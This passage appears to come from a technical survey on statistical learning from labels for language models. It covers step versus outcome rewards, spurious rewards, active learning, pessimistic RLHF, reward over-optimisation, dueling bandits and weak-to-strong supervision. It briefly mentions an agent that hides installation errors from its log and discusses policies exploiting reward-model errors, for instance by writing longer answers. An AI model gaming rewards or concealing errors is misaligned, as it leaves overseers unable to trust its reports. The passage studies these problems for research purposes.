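Step scores that are individually wrong but add up to the right totals on the labelled attempts can still give the right totals for a new policy. Suppose an attempt consists of a method, A or B, followed by a finish, C or D, and both methods lead to the same intermediate result. If A with C scores 0.3, A with D scores 0.7 and B with C scores 0.5, then B with D must score 0.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, although nobody has scored that combination. The labels don't determine how much of each score belongs to the method and how much to the finish, but this doesn't affect the total because every complete attempt contains one of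 each.

The comparison depends heavily on Assumption 3. Suppose that at each of ten steps, the trained policy always takes an action that the labelled attempts took half the time, and the action doesn't affect which situation comes next. Each action is then twice as common under the trained policy as in the labelled attempts, so $C$ is 2. But the complete sequence of ten actions is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as common, and an analysis based on complete attempts would need this larger number.

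For language models, this advantage mostly disappears if each token counts as a step, because the situation then includes all the text so far and two different beginnings never lead to the same one. In their analysis of DPO, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. Their result is more useful for a game or a robot, where different histories can lead to the same position.

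Assumption 2 is common in learning theory, but a real reward model may not be able to represent the true scores. Assumption 1 is harder to defend when people judge the steps. If an attempt reaches the right number through two errors that cancel, its outcome label is 1, but an annotator would mark two of its steps as wrong. The sum of the step judgements and the outcome label then measure different things. Developers who only care about the final number can assign the whole outcome to the last step, and the assumption holds, but outcome labels don't contain all the information they need if they want sound reasoning.

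Even when all three assumptions hold, "nearly as good" can still mean a considerable difference. For a fixed error, the bound on the number of outcome labels grows as $H^3$, so twice as many steps could require eight times as many labels. Jia and colleagues say some of this dependence on $H$ may be removable.

The best-known experiment in favour of step labels is by Lightman and colleagues (2023). They trained verifiers, models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, using either automatic checks of the final answer or people's judgements of each step. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), step labels improved performance by about 8%. The experiment trained verifiers to judge finished solutions, while the theorem concerns how well a learner can estimate and improve a policy. The annotators also gave many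 judgements per solution and could catch faulty reasoning that led to a correct answer. The result is good evidence that step labels make a set of solutions more useful, but it doesn't show whether they are worth their cost.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice probably comes from the training algorithms and not from a lack of information in outcome labels. Their theorem does not justify so strong a conclusion for language models, because Assumption 1 may fail and Assumption 3 gives little benefit at the token level.

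Developers can also produce step scores from outcome checks. They stop an attempt after a step, let a policy complete it many times, and record how often the completions pass. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in this success rate caused by each step is a valid step score, whichever policy completes the attempts. Using the success rate itself as the step score can rank attempts wrongly. Suppose the rate starts at 0.6. One two-step attempt raises it to 0.9 and ends with a score of 0.9, while another lowers it to 0.5 but ends with a score of 1. Adding up the success rates after each step gives 1.8 for the first attempt and 1.5 for the better one. Adding up the changes gives 0.3 and 0.4, which is the right order. The changes always add up to the final score minus the starting success rate, so a high success rate partway through doesn't raise an attempt's total. This method replaces human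 step labels with extra attempts, so it needs less annotation but more computing.

### Random and wrong rewards

A check that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often gives no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training on such a check's verdicts could still greatly improve a model's results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives the gains in percentage points from the first version of the paper.

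| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance alone | 21.4 |
| Use of the required answer format | 13.8 |

Correct rewards beat random ones by only 7.7 points. The gain from rewarding incorrect answers is even more surprising, because that reward favours wrong answers over right ones. *Checking the Checkers* reports that models from other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. It also reports that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

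In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to a limit built into GRPO. The method restricts how far one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Once the probability reaches a limit, training can only move it back the other way. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often. An unlikely token can reach either limit, but a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08 to reach the upper one, which is impossible. Only the lower limit affects it, so its probability tends to rise. Training therefore strengthens what the model already does most often. In Qwen2.5-Math, the habit they identified was reasoning in the style of computer code, which tended to go with correct answers.

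Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models had to complete each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. This would explain why the gains depend on the model and the age of the test.

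Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a prompt unrelated to the mathematics improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reports of gains from reinforcement learning, including the original report by Shao, Li and colleagues, for understating the baselines. They argue that training should at least beat better prompting.

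Researchers also disagree about the effect of the limit on updates. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, under random rewards, the limit mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability over different tokens, and does not give the model an informative signal to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the limit's effect too small to explain the gains. That work also saw gains in models outside the Qwen family, and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, limits and models, so the review treats the cause as an open question.

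The contamination evidence is the strongest evidence against the MATH-500 gains reflecting better reasoning, because it includes a test on new problems. It doesn't fully explain why random rewards bring out the stored answers, so the limit on updates could also play a part. A large gain after training on a few weak labels doesn't show that the model learned anything from the labels. A run with random rewards and a benchmark newer than the model are both useful controls.

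*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. It compares versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training and mid-training, the next stage. The earliest versions barely improve with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improve with correct rewards but still gain little from random ones. In mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reach high accuracy. The number of useful labels a policy needs therefore depends on its earlier training, which the standard bounds don't take into account.

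## Choosing which documents and answers get labelled

Developers can get more out of a limited number of labels by choosing which items to label. In active learning, the learner selects items from an unlabelled pool one at a time, using the labels it has already received to choose the next. In RLHF, the policy affects which answers get labelled, even if nobody planned it, because annotators compare answers that the policy generated. In both cases the labelled items are not a random sample, and the labels may provide a lot of information about some items and almost none about others.

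### When choosing saves labels

Suppose documents have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every document above some unknown threshold is good while the rest are bad. A passive learner gets labels for documents chosen at random. The threshold lies between the highest-scoring document labelled bad and the lowest-scoring one labelled good, and with $n$ labels this gap is of order $1/n$. An error of 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

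An active learner can use binary search, requesting the label of a document in the middle of the range, discarding the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeating. Ten labels narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width. Making the error another thousand times smaller takes about ten more labels, whereas the passive learner would need about a thousand times as many labels as before.

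Noise makes this harder, because one wrong label sends the search into the wrong half. If annotators make random mistakes 30% of the time, the learner can collect labels from 39 of them for each document and follow the majority. The majority is then wrong about 0.4% of the time, so all ten steps are right about 96% of the time. The search now takes 390 labels instead of 10, but the same noise raises the passive learner's requirement from 1,000 labels to about 6,000.

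Labelling mistakes are more harmful when they become more common near the threshold. Suppose annotators are right with probability $0.5+t$ about a document at distance $t$ from the threshold. Finding out which side the document is on then takes about $1/t^2$ labels. A learner whose threshold is off by $t$ has an error rate $t^2$ higher than the best rule's. To get within 0.001 of the best error rate, an active learner must therefore place the threshold to within about 0.03, which takes about 1,000 labels. A passive learner needs tens of thousands, because only a few per cent of its random documents lie that close to the threshold. The active learner keeps an advantage, but it now needs ten times as many labels to make the gap from the best error rate ten times smaller. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) proves a general version of this result for Tsybakov noise, a condition that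 limits how many items can have nearly random labels. Under this condition, active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning except at extreme noise levels.

The savings are least reliable when no candidate rule is perfect. Suppose documents scoring above 0.6 are good and those below are bad, except that those between 0.1 and 0.4 are good forum posts. Binary search gets a label of "bad" at 0.5 and never samples below 0.5 again. It ends with a threshold of 0.6, which rejects all the forum posts and misclassifies 30% of documents. A threshold of 0.1 would misclassify only 20%, and a modest random sample would have shown this. The survey *Active Learning* (2020) cites a result by Kääriäinen that, without a perfect rule, active learning typically no longer gives an exponential improvement.

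The survey also distinguishes between finding an accurate rule and guaranteeing its accuracy. For example, a rule that rejects every document may be right 99.9% of the time. Coming up with this rule takes no labels, but to confirm its accuracy with 95% confidence, a team would need to label about 3,000 random documents and find no good ones.

### Grading clusters of documents

Similar web documents often have similar quality. *TBDFILTERING*, by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues at Google (2026), uses this to reduce the number of documents that a language model has to grade. The method turns each document into a list of 768 numbers, then repeatedly merges nearby clusters to build a tree, with large, broad clusters at the top and small, specific ones at the bottom.

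The algorithm begins with the whole corpus as one cluster and has a language model grade $N$ randomly chosen documents from it. If their average quality is above an upper threshold, the algorithm keeps the whole cluster. If the average is below a lower threshold, the algorithm discards the cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster into the next level of the tree and repeats the process on each part. Most labels therefore go to the parts of the corpus where quality is mixed.

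If the algorithm ends with $K$ clusters, it has examined at most $2K$, because every split produces at least two. At $N$ grades per cluster, it therefore needs at most $2KN$ grades. With 1,000 final clusters and 100 grades for each cluster examined, the limit is 200,000 grades, whatever the size of the corpus. The number of final clusters stays small only if the tree divides the documents into a few branches that are each almost entirely good or almost entirely bad.

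Busa-Fekete and colleagues also prove a guarantee about quality. Let grades run from 0 to 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average quality of the kept documents is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1.3K/\delta)}{N}}$$

below the upper threshold, and the average quality of the discarded documents is no more than the same amount above the lower one. For 1,000 clusters, 100 grades per cluster and 95% confidence, this slack is about 0.32. In one of their settings, the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.6. The guarantee would then allow the discarded documents to average 0.52 and the kept ones 0.28, so it doesn't even ensure that the kept documents are better. Reducing the slack to 0.05 would take about 4,100 grades per cluster.

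The real errors are probably much smaller, since the bound must hold for every cluster at once and for the most variable grades possible. In their experiments, the team used less conservative Bayesian intervals instead. They say 100 grades are enough to estimate a cluster's quality to within roughly 0.01. That seems optimistic, because the standard error is 0.02 if grades on the original scale of 0 to 5 typically vary by one point within a cluster.

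Researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, each on 172 billion tokens from one of three web datasets, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade documents. Filtering the text improved results on eight benchmarks by an average of 1–5% relative to the unfiltered model's score. The largest gains were on ARC, a science test, where they averaged 14% with FineWeb-Edu's grading instructions and 10% with more general ones. The gains on one dataset, C4, are hard to interpret. It has only 173 billion tokens, so selecting 172 billion would leave out almost nothing unless some documents were repeated.

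The models trained on this text also did better than models trained on text selected by FineWeb-Edu's classifier at the two smaller sizes and about equally well at 4 billion parameters. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because the two filters were trained on grades from different language models. Training an ordinary quality classifier on Gemini's grades would show how much of the difference comes from the clusters.

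Their filter graded fewer than 10% of the text chunks. For FineWeb, which has about 6 billion chunks, that could still mean up to 600 million grades, while Gold and colleagues trained ELMOD's filter on 1.4 million. The method uses fewer labels than grading every chunk, but it may use many more than a classifier does.

Grading by cluster also works better for judging quality than for finding hazardous documents. The team found that grades varied less within clusters than across the corpus, and less still within smaller clusters, so most documents are probably similar in quality to others in their cluster. But if 1% of a cluster is hazardous, a random sample of 100 documents will contain no hazardous ones 37% of the time. Even when the sample includes a hazardous document, that document hardly changes the average grade, so the algorithm keeps the whole cluster.

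### Answers that nobody compared

Web documents exist before anyone labels them, but a policy keeps generating new answers as it trains. Annotators compare answers from an early version of the policy. Training then moves the policy towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, which may be unlike any the annotators compared. How well this works depends on coverage, which is the extent to which the compared answers include ones similar to those the policy later produces.

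Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have a true reward of 0. Annotators have compared A with B thousands of times, but C with A only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the reward function that best fits the data gives C the highest reward allowed, and a policy that chooses the highest-scoring answer always gives C. On average, the policy therefore loses at least 0.27 units of reward, however many more times annotators compare A with B.

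In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that this is a general weakness of the standard fit. In some problems, the resulting policy's average loss stays above 0.1 however many comparisons the dataset contains. They analyse a pessimistic remedy that scores each answer at the low end of the range consistent with the data. If the comparisons cover the best answers well enough, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, for $d$ features and $n$ comparisons.

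Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, explain pessimism with direct scores instead of comparisons. One option has an average score of 1 and the data contain 999 noisy scores for it. Another has an average of 0, and the data contain a single score. With a standard deviation of 1, that single score beats the first option's average about 16% of the time. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty from each option's average:

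$$b_a=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4A/\delta)}{N_a}},$$

where $A$ is the number of options, $N_a$ is the number of scores for option $a$, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.1 for the first option and 3.2 for the second. The second option now wins only if its single score is above about 4.1, which happens roughly twice in 100,000 datasets.

Pessimism doesn't require good coverage of every option. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and enough data, the loss is at most

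$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\ln(4A/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the total number of scores and $1/C^\star$ is the best option's expected share of them. If the best option makes up 2% of the data, the learner needs about 50 times as much data as it would if nearly all the scores were for that option. Bad options can be rare without any such cost. But if the best option never appears in the data, the learner has no reason to choose it.

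A reward model generalizes from one answer to another through their shared features, so coverage depends on how the compared answers differ. If annotators always compared answers of similar length, even millions of comparisons would provide little information about how length affects the reward. A policy could then get high scores by writing much longer answers.

This uncertainty is hard to measure in a large network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can serve as a form of pessimism. It is only a rough substitute, since an answer can be common under the starting model even if nobody has compared it. Chen and colleagues' alternative, value-incentivized preference optimisation (VPO), builds pessimism into the reward model's training. Among reward functions that explain the comparisons about equally well, it favours those under which the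 policy can gain the least over a fixed reference policy. It would therefore tend to reject the function that gives C an enormous reward after one lucky win. The reference policy is necessary because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards.

### Reward over-optimisation

When training exploits errors in the reward model, the measured reward keeps rising while the quality of the answers stops improving or falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. They plot it against how far training has moved the policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ between the trained policy and the starting model. For instance, a policy that draws only from the top 1% of the starting model's answers has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6.

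Gao and colleagues measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against the proxies. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the following formula described the gold reward gained through reinforcement learning:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the sizes of the proxy and its training set. The gold reward peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls back to its starting value at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ is three times $\beta$, the peak is at a divergence ($d^2$) of about 55, and the gain is gone by about 400. The peak always comes at about 14% of the divergence at which the gain disappears, so a team that has only the proxy's score could easily train for too long.

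Larger policies started out better and gained less from training, but over-optimised by a similar amount. A penalty on divergence raised the proxy's score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward. In that experiment, the penalty worked no better than stopping training earlier, which counts against relying on such a penalty as a form of pessimism.

Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold rewards and found that the same formula fitted the results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

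Gao and colleagues didn't find a clear law for how the number of comparisons affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. They choose $M$ pairs for comparison without knowing anything about the rewards, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A policy with divergence $K$ can then improve on the starting model by at most

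$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The term with $M$ comes from counting the relevant answers. The $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ answers, and about $2pM$ of them are relevant to the prompt. There is no reason to expect any other answer to be better than average, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant compared answers. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a normal distribution is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

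Extra comparisons raise the limit only slowly because of the logarithm. With 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts, and no information carried from one prompt to another, $2pM$ is 600 and the limit is about 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 4.2. In the first case, letting the divergence exceed 6.4 can't raise the limit any further, so the model also gives a stopping point.

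Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and compared up to 300,000 pairs. The law fitted the results with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%. Growth with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ also fitted significantly better than growth with $M$ or $\sqrt M$, which is stronger evidence than the high $R^2$ because many smooth curves would fit well on that measure. The pattern also held with noisy labels and with different optimisation methods.

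The law limits the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls with further optimisation. In the proof, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy for which more optimisation never takes the gain below its guaranteed level. But real proxies may give high scores to answers that annotators never compared, as in the example with answer C. The model also assumes that the pairs are fixed in advance. If annotators later compare answers from the improved policy, they choose among better candidates, and the limit for the original dataset no longer applies.

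### Choosing comparisons during training

Dueling bandits are the standard model for collecting comparisons while learning from them. In each round, the learner picks two answers and an annotator says which is better. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) measure performance by regret, which in each round is the best answer's reward minus the average reward of the two compared answers. If the best answer is worth 1 and the learner shows answers worth 0.9 and 0.5, the regret is 0.3. Regret matters when the annotators are also users who have to read the answers.

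A good learner's total regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so its average regret falls towards zero. To achieve this, the learner has to explore by sometimes comparing answers that don't currently look best. Suppose C is the best answer but loses its only comparison. A learner that always follows its current estimates may never try C again. An optimistic learner scores each answer at the high end of what the data allow, so it tries C again. Optimism is appropriate when more labels will be collected, but a fixed dataset requires pessimism because nothing can correct an overestimate.

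Chen and colleagues describe an optimistic version of VPO. The current policy writes two answers, an annotator compares them, and the next fit favours reward functions under which the best policy could gain a lot. This explores without an explicit measure of uncertainty. For rewards that are a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features, the regret bound grows with $\sqrt{dT}$, but it also contains the factor

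$$\exp\left(2r_{\max}+\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ limits the size of the reward function's weights and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 160,000. Even with one feature, and ignoring other constants, the bound would fall below one unit of regret per comparison only after about 26 billion comparisons.

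Chen and colleagues also report a refinement by Li and Yan, which compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy and updates the reference policy as training continues. For a finite list of answers, its regret bound avoids the exponential factor but grows slightly faster, as $T^{0.52}$ when $\beta=0.1$.

Exponential factors also appear because lopsided comparisons carry little information. If rewards range from −5 to 5, two answers can differ by as much as 10. Comparing answers that far apart gives about 1/22,000 of a unit of information, while an even comparison gives 1/4. Earlier bounds multiplied the whole regret by 22,000, as if all comparisons were this uninformative. But a learner with low regret mostly compares good answers with each other, and those comparisons are close to even.

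Two papers from 2026 use this to improve the bounds without assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, first pick the answer with the highest estimated reward. They then choose an opponent that has a high estimated reward itself, or about which plausible reward functions disagree. Ben Yahmed and colleagues choose both answers together, by maximising

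$$\hat f(x)+\hat f(x')+\omega(x,x'),$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated reward and $\omega$ is the largest disagreement between plausible reward functions about the gap between $x$ and $x'$. Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 3, 2.8 and 0. The disagreement is 0.5 about the gap between the first two answers and 2 about the gap between the first and the third. The first pair scores 6.3 and the other scores 5, so the learner compares the two good answers. If the disagreement about the weak answer were 4 instead of 2, that pair would score 7 and the learner would test it. Comparing an answer with itself earns no bonus, because there is no uncertainty about a gap of zero.

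Both papers remove the exponential factor from the part of the regret that grows with $\sqrt T$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that comparisons are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward. But the exponential factor remains in a second term that grows more slowly, so this holds only after a very large number of comparisons. If that term is around 22,000, it stays above $\sqrt T$ for about the first 500 million comparisons. Both methods also have to search through all plausible reward functions, which is impractical for a large network without an approximation.

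Choosing comparisons adaptively also makes the dataset harder to reproduce. If a few early results differ, two runs can favour different answers and compare different pairs from then on. Deb, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, point out that this affects anyone who wants to audit a preference dataset. They call a learner replicable if two runs with the same internal random numbers but separate annotators make the same sequence of comparisons with probability at least $1-\rho$.

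Their learners achieve this by rounding the estimated win rates to a grid whose position is random but shared by both runs. If two runs estimate 0.612 and 0.618 and the grid spacing is 0.1, they round to different values only 6% of the time. But the rounding is coarse, so the learners need many more comparisons to tell good answers apart. For $k$ answers, this multiplies the regret bound by $k^2/\rho^2$ under a strong assumption about how consistently preferences follow a single ranking, and by $k^4/\rho^2$ under a weaker one. With ten answers and $\rho=0.1$, these factors are 10,000 and 1 million. The team doesn't know whether the larger factor is necessary.

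A replicable dataset can still have poor coverage. A learner that keeps regret low collects few comparisons involving bad answers, so a reward model trained on its data may be unreliable when another policy produces such answers.

### Learning when the loss is hidden

In a bandit problem, the learner observes the reward for its own action. Partial monitoring is a more general framework in which the learner may not see its loss. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the world determines an outcome. One table gives the loss for each combination of action and outcome, and another gives the signal the learner sees. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single action in hindsight.

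With finitely many actions and outcomes, only four growth rates are possible. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) proved this for most games with two outcomes and named the categories trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for all finite games. A document filter can belong to any of the four categories, depending on what the team can find out. In every row of the table except the first, a mistake counts as a loss of 1. The last column leaves out constants.

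| What the team can find out | Category | Regret grows as | Regret after a million documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, because bad documents do no harm and keeping is always best | Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Whether each kept document was good | Easy | $\sqrt T$ | 1,000 |
| The quality of a document only if someone inspects it, at a cost of 1 | Hard | $T^{2/3}$ | 10,000 |
| Nothing about the quality of any document | Hopeless | $T$ | 1,000,000 |

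In the easy case, the team learns by keeping documents. When keeping and discarding are almost equally good, the team needs the most evidence to choose between them, but it loses little by keeping documents to get it. In the hard case, every inspection adds the same loss, however close the decision is. With 10,000 inspections, the team can estimate the share of good documents to within about 0.01. The remaining error can add a loss of up to about 0.01 per document, or 10,000 over a million documents, and the inspections add another 10,000. More inspections would add more loss than they prevent, and fewer would leave larger errors.

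The filter moves into the easy category if an inspection incurs less than half the loss of a mistake. Inspecting is then sometimes the best action in its own right, for instance when half of the documents are good.

A team that checks the documents its filter keeps, but never the ones it discards, faces a problem called apple tasting. The name comes from a worker who can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 1 or 0 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. For a filter that treats all documents alike, this is the easy game in the table, but the learner can achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate only if it sometimes keeps documents it expects to be bad.

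A filter that never gets labels for any of the documents it rejects can keep making the same mistakes indefinitely. Suppose it rejects every forum post, and good forum posts make up 10% of all documents. It is then wrong on at least 10% of documents, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$, the number of documents. Checks of the kept documents may still all come back "good", because they measure precision and give no information about recall.

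The standard remedy is to inspect some of the rejected items at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes an apple-tasting algorithm by Helmbold and colleagues that does this. After $t$ inspections and $m$ mistakes, it inspects each item it would otherwise reject with probability $\sqrt{(m+1)/t}$. After 10,000 inspections and 24 mistakes, it would inspect 5% of these items. The share falls if mistakes become rarer. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses which item to judge next, which combines apple tasting with active learning.

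Pre-training is often closer to the hard case, because keeping a document doesn't show whether it helped the model. When Gold and colleagues compared thresholds, for example, each training run gave them one result for the whole filter and none for individual documents.

Some RLHF problems are hopeless in the same sense, such as judging the agent that hides installation errors from its log. That problem stops being hopeless only if developers add an action that produces a different signal, such as running the installed software.

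### From simple models to large networks

Most of these theorems assume a short list of options or a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features. As Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, developers can train the whole network instead of keeping the features fixed, so the theorems may not apply to language models.

The theory's negative results carry over to large networks more easily than its guarantees do. Any reward model flexible enough to represent answers A, B and C can overrate C after C wins a single comparison by chance. A larger network doesn't fix this, because the cause is missing data. A pre-trained network might still give C a sensible score because C resembles other bad answers, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

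The guarantees for general reward functions cover more than weighted sums, but they aren't necessarily informative about networks. Zhang and colleagues and Ben Yahmed and colleagues both assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. Their bounds also depend on versions of the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of comparisons in a row that a learner can predict wrongly despite having correctly fitted all the earlier ones. For a weighted sum of $d$ features, this dimension is about $d$. If a network could give every answer an unrelated score, the dimension would be about the number of possible answers, and the bound would be useless. The bounds help only if the network's scores for different answers are related in a way that keeps the dimension small, and nobody has shown this for the reward models that developers use.

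Experiments give a better reason to take simple models seriously. The model of Aouad and colleagues is cruder than a weighted sum, since it treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated, yet it correctly predicted the shape of the gain's growth curve in networks with up to 4 billion parameters. The constants had to be estimated from the data. The test also used a reward model as the annotator, and another network may imitate its judgements more easily than people's.

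Partial monitoring has a similar limit. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the four categories to problems with finitely many actions and linear losses, but calls a full classification for continuous actions an open question. The growth rates in the table therefore may not apply to training a network. The hopeless case still applies, because no learner, however large, can recover information that the signals don't contain.

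## Labels made by other models

Language models can replace human annotators in fine-tuning, as they did when they graded some of Olmo 3 Think's answers. Researchers call this AI feedback. The annotating model reads a prompt, two answers and written criteria for a good answer, then picks the better one. Developers train on its choices with the same methods they use for human choices. They can also record the probability the model gave to each option, as a measure of its confidence.

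Labels made by other models are cheap and plentiful, so developers are short of labels they can trust rather than labels in general. How much one model can learn from another's labels depends partly on which of the two is better at the task.

### Stronger and equal annotators

Labels from a stronger annotator can teach a model things it didn't know. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, used GPT-4o as the annotator. Large models wrote answers to 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored them at a cost of about $10,000, or less than four cents per prompt. The developers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a lower-scoring one, and its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.0. GPT-4o's scores are still weak labels. The paper cites an estimate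 that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, although some of the disagreement must come from people who disagree with one another.

A model gains less from an annotator that is its equal. In the extreme case, it imitates its own answers. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$. If it imitates random samples of its own answers, the average push on its parameters is

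$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)=\sum_y\nabla p_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Imitating only its most probable answers does change the model, but mainly by strengthening the habits it already has. Geng and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 prompts, and its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 62.7.

They then paired each of these answers with one from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and trained the 8B model to prefer its own, which raised its average to 64.3. Training it to prefer the smaller model's answers instead lowered the average to 63.2, so it mattered which answer was labeled as better. The new information in these labels came from the developers, who knew that the larger model is usually better.

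### The weak-to-strong experiment

Developers of the most capable models have no stronger annotator, and people may become weaker judges than the models they supervise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation at OpenAI by letting a small model supervise a large one. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned the large model, the student, on these weak labels. To find out what the student could have achieved, they also fine-tuned a copy of it on correct labels. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

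$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student is right 70% of the time, and the copy trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, the student has recovered half of the gap, or 10 of the 20 percentage points between the supervisor and the copy.

A GPT-4 student trained on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on language classification tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions, even when they contradicted the weak labels, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, and no method worked in every setting.

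*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) investigates how a student with 60% accuracy, trained by a supervisor with 70%, can reach 75%. It examines complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has knowledge the other lacks, as a possible explanation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) mathematically models a related idea, in which weak labels bring out a feature that the student acquired in pre-training and leave its other features intact.

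Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The student's pre-training text came from people who can do the experiment's tasks well, whereas no text shows performance beyond human ability. Future models may also represent human judgement so well that they easily copy people's mistakes, while GPT-4 was less likely to learn the particular mistakes of a small model.

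### Why a student can correct its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why a student model often doesn't learn to reproduce all of its teacher's wrong labels, even when it is large enough to do so. The theory of random label flips doesn't explain this, because a teacher model that mislabels an item gives it the same wrong label every time.

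One of their examples uses a crude teacher that labels a text positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves all others unlabelled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on these two words, in which case it copies every label, right or wrong, and can only guess about the remaining texts. A student built on a pre-trained representation of whole sentences corrects some of the wrong labels and does reasonably well on the unlabelled texts.

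Lang and colleagues explain the difference with neighbourhoods, which are sets of similar items such as paraphrases of a text. A student is robust if it usually gives an item and its neighbours the same label. Among the items of one true class, let $B$ be those that the teacher labels wrongly and $A$ those it labels correctly. The data satisfy $(c,q)$-expansion if every subset $U$ of $B$ with $P(U\mid B)>q$ has enough neighbours in $A$:

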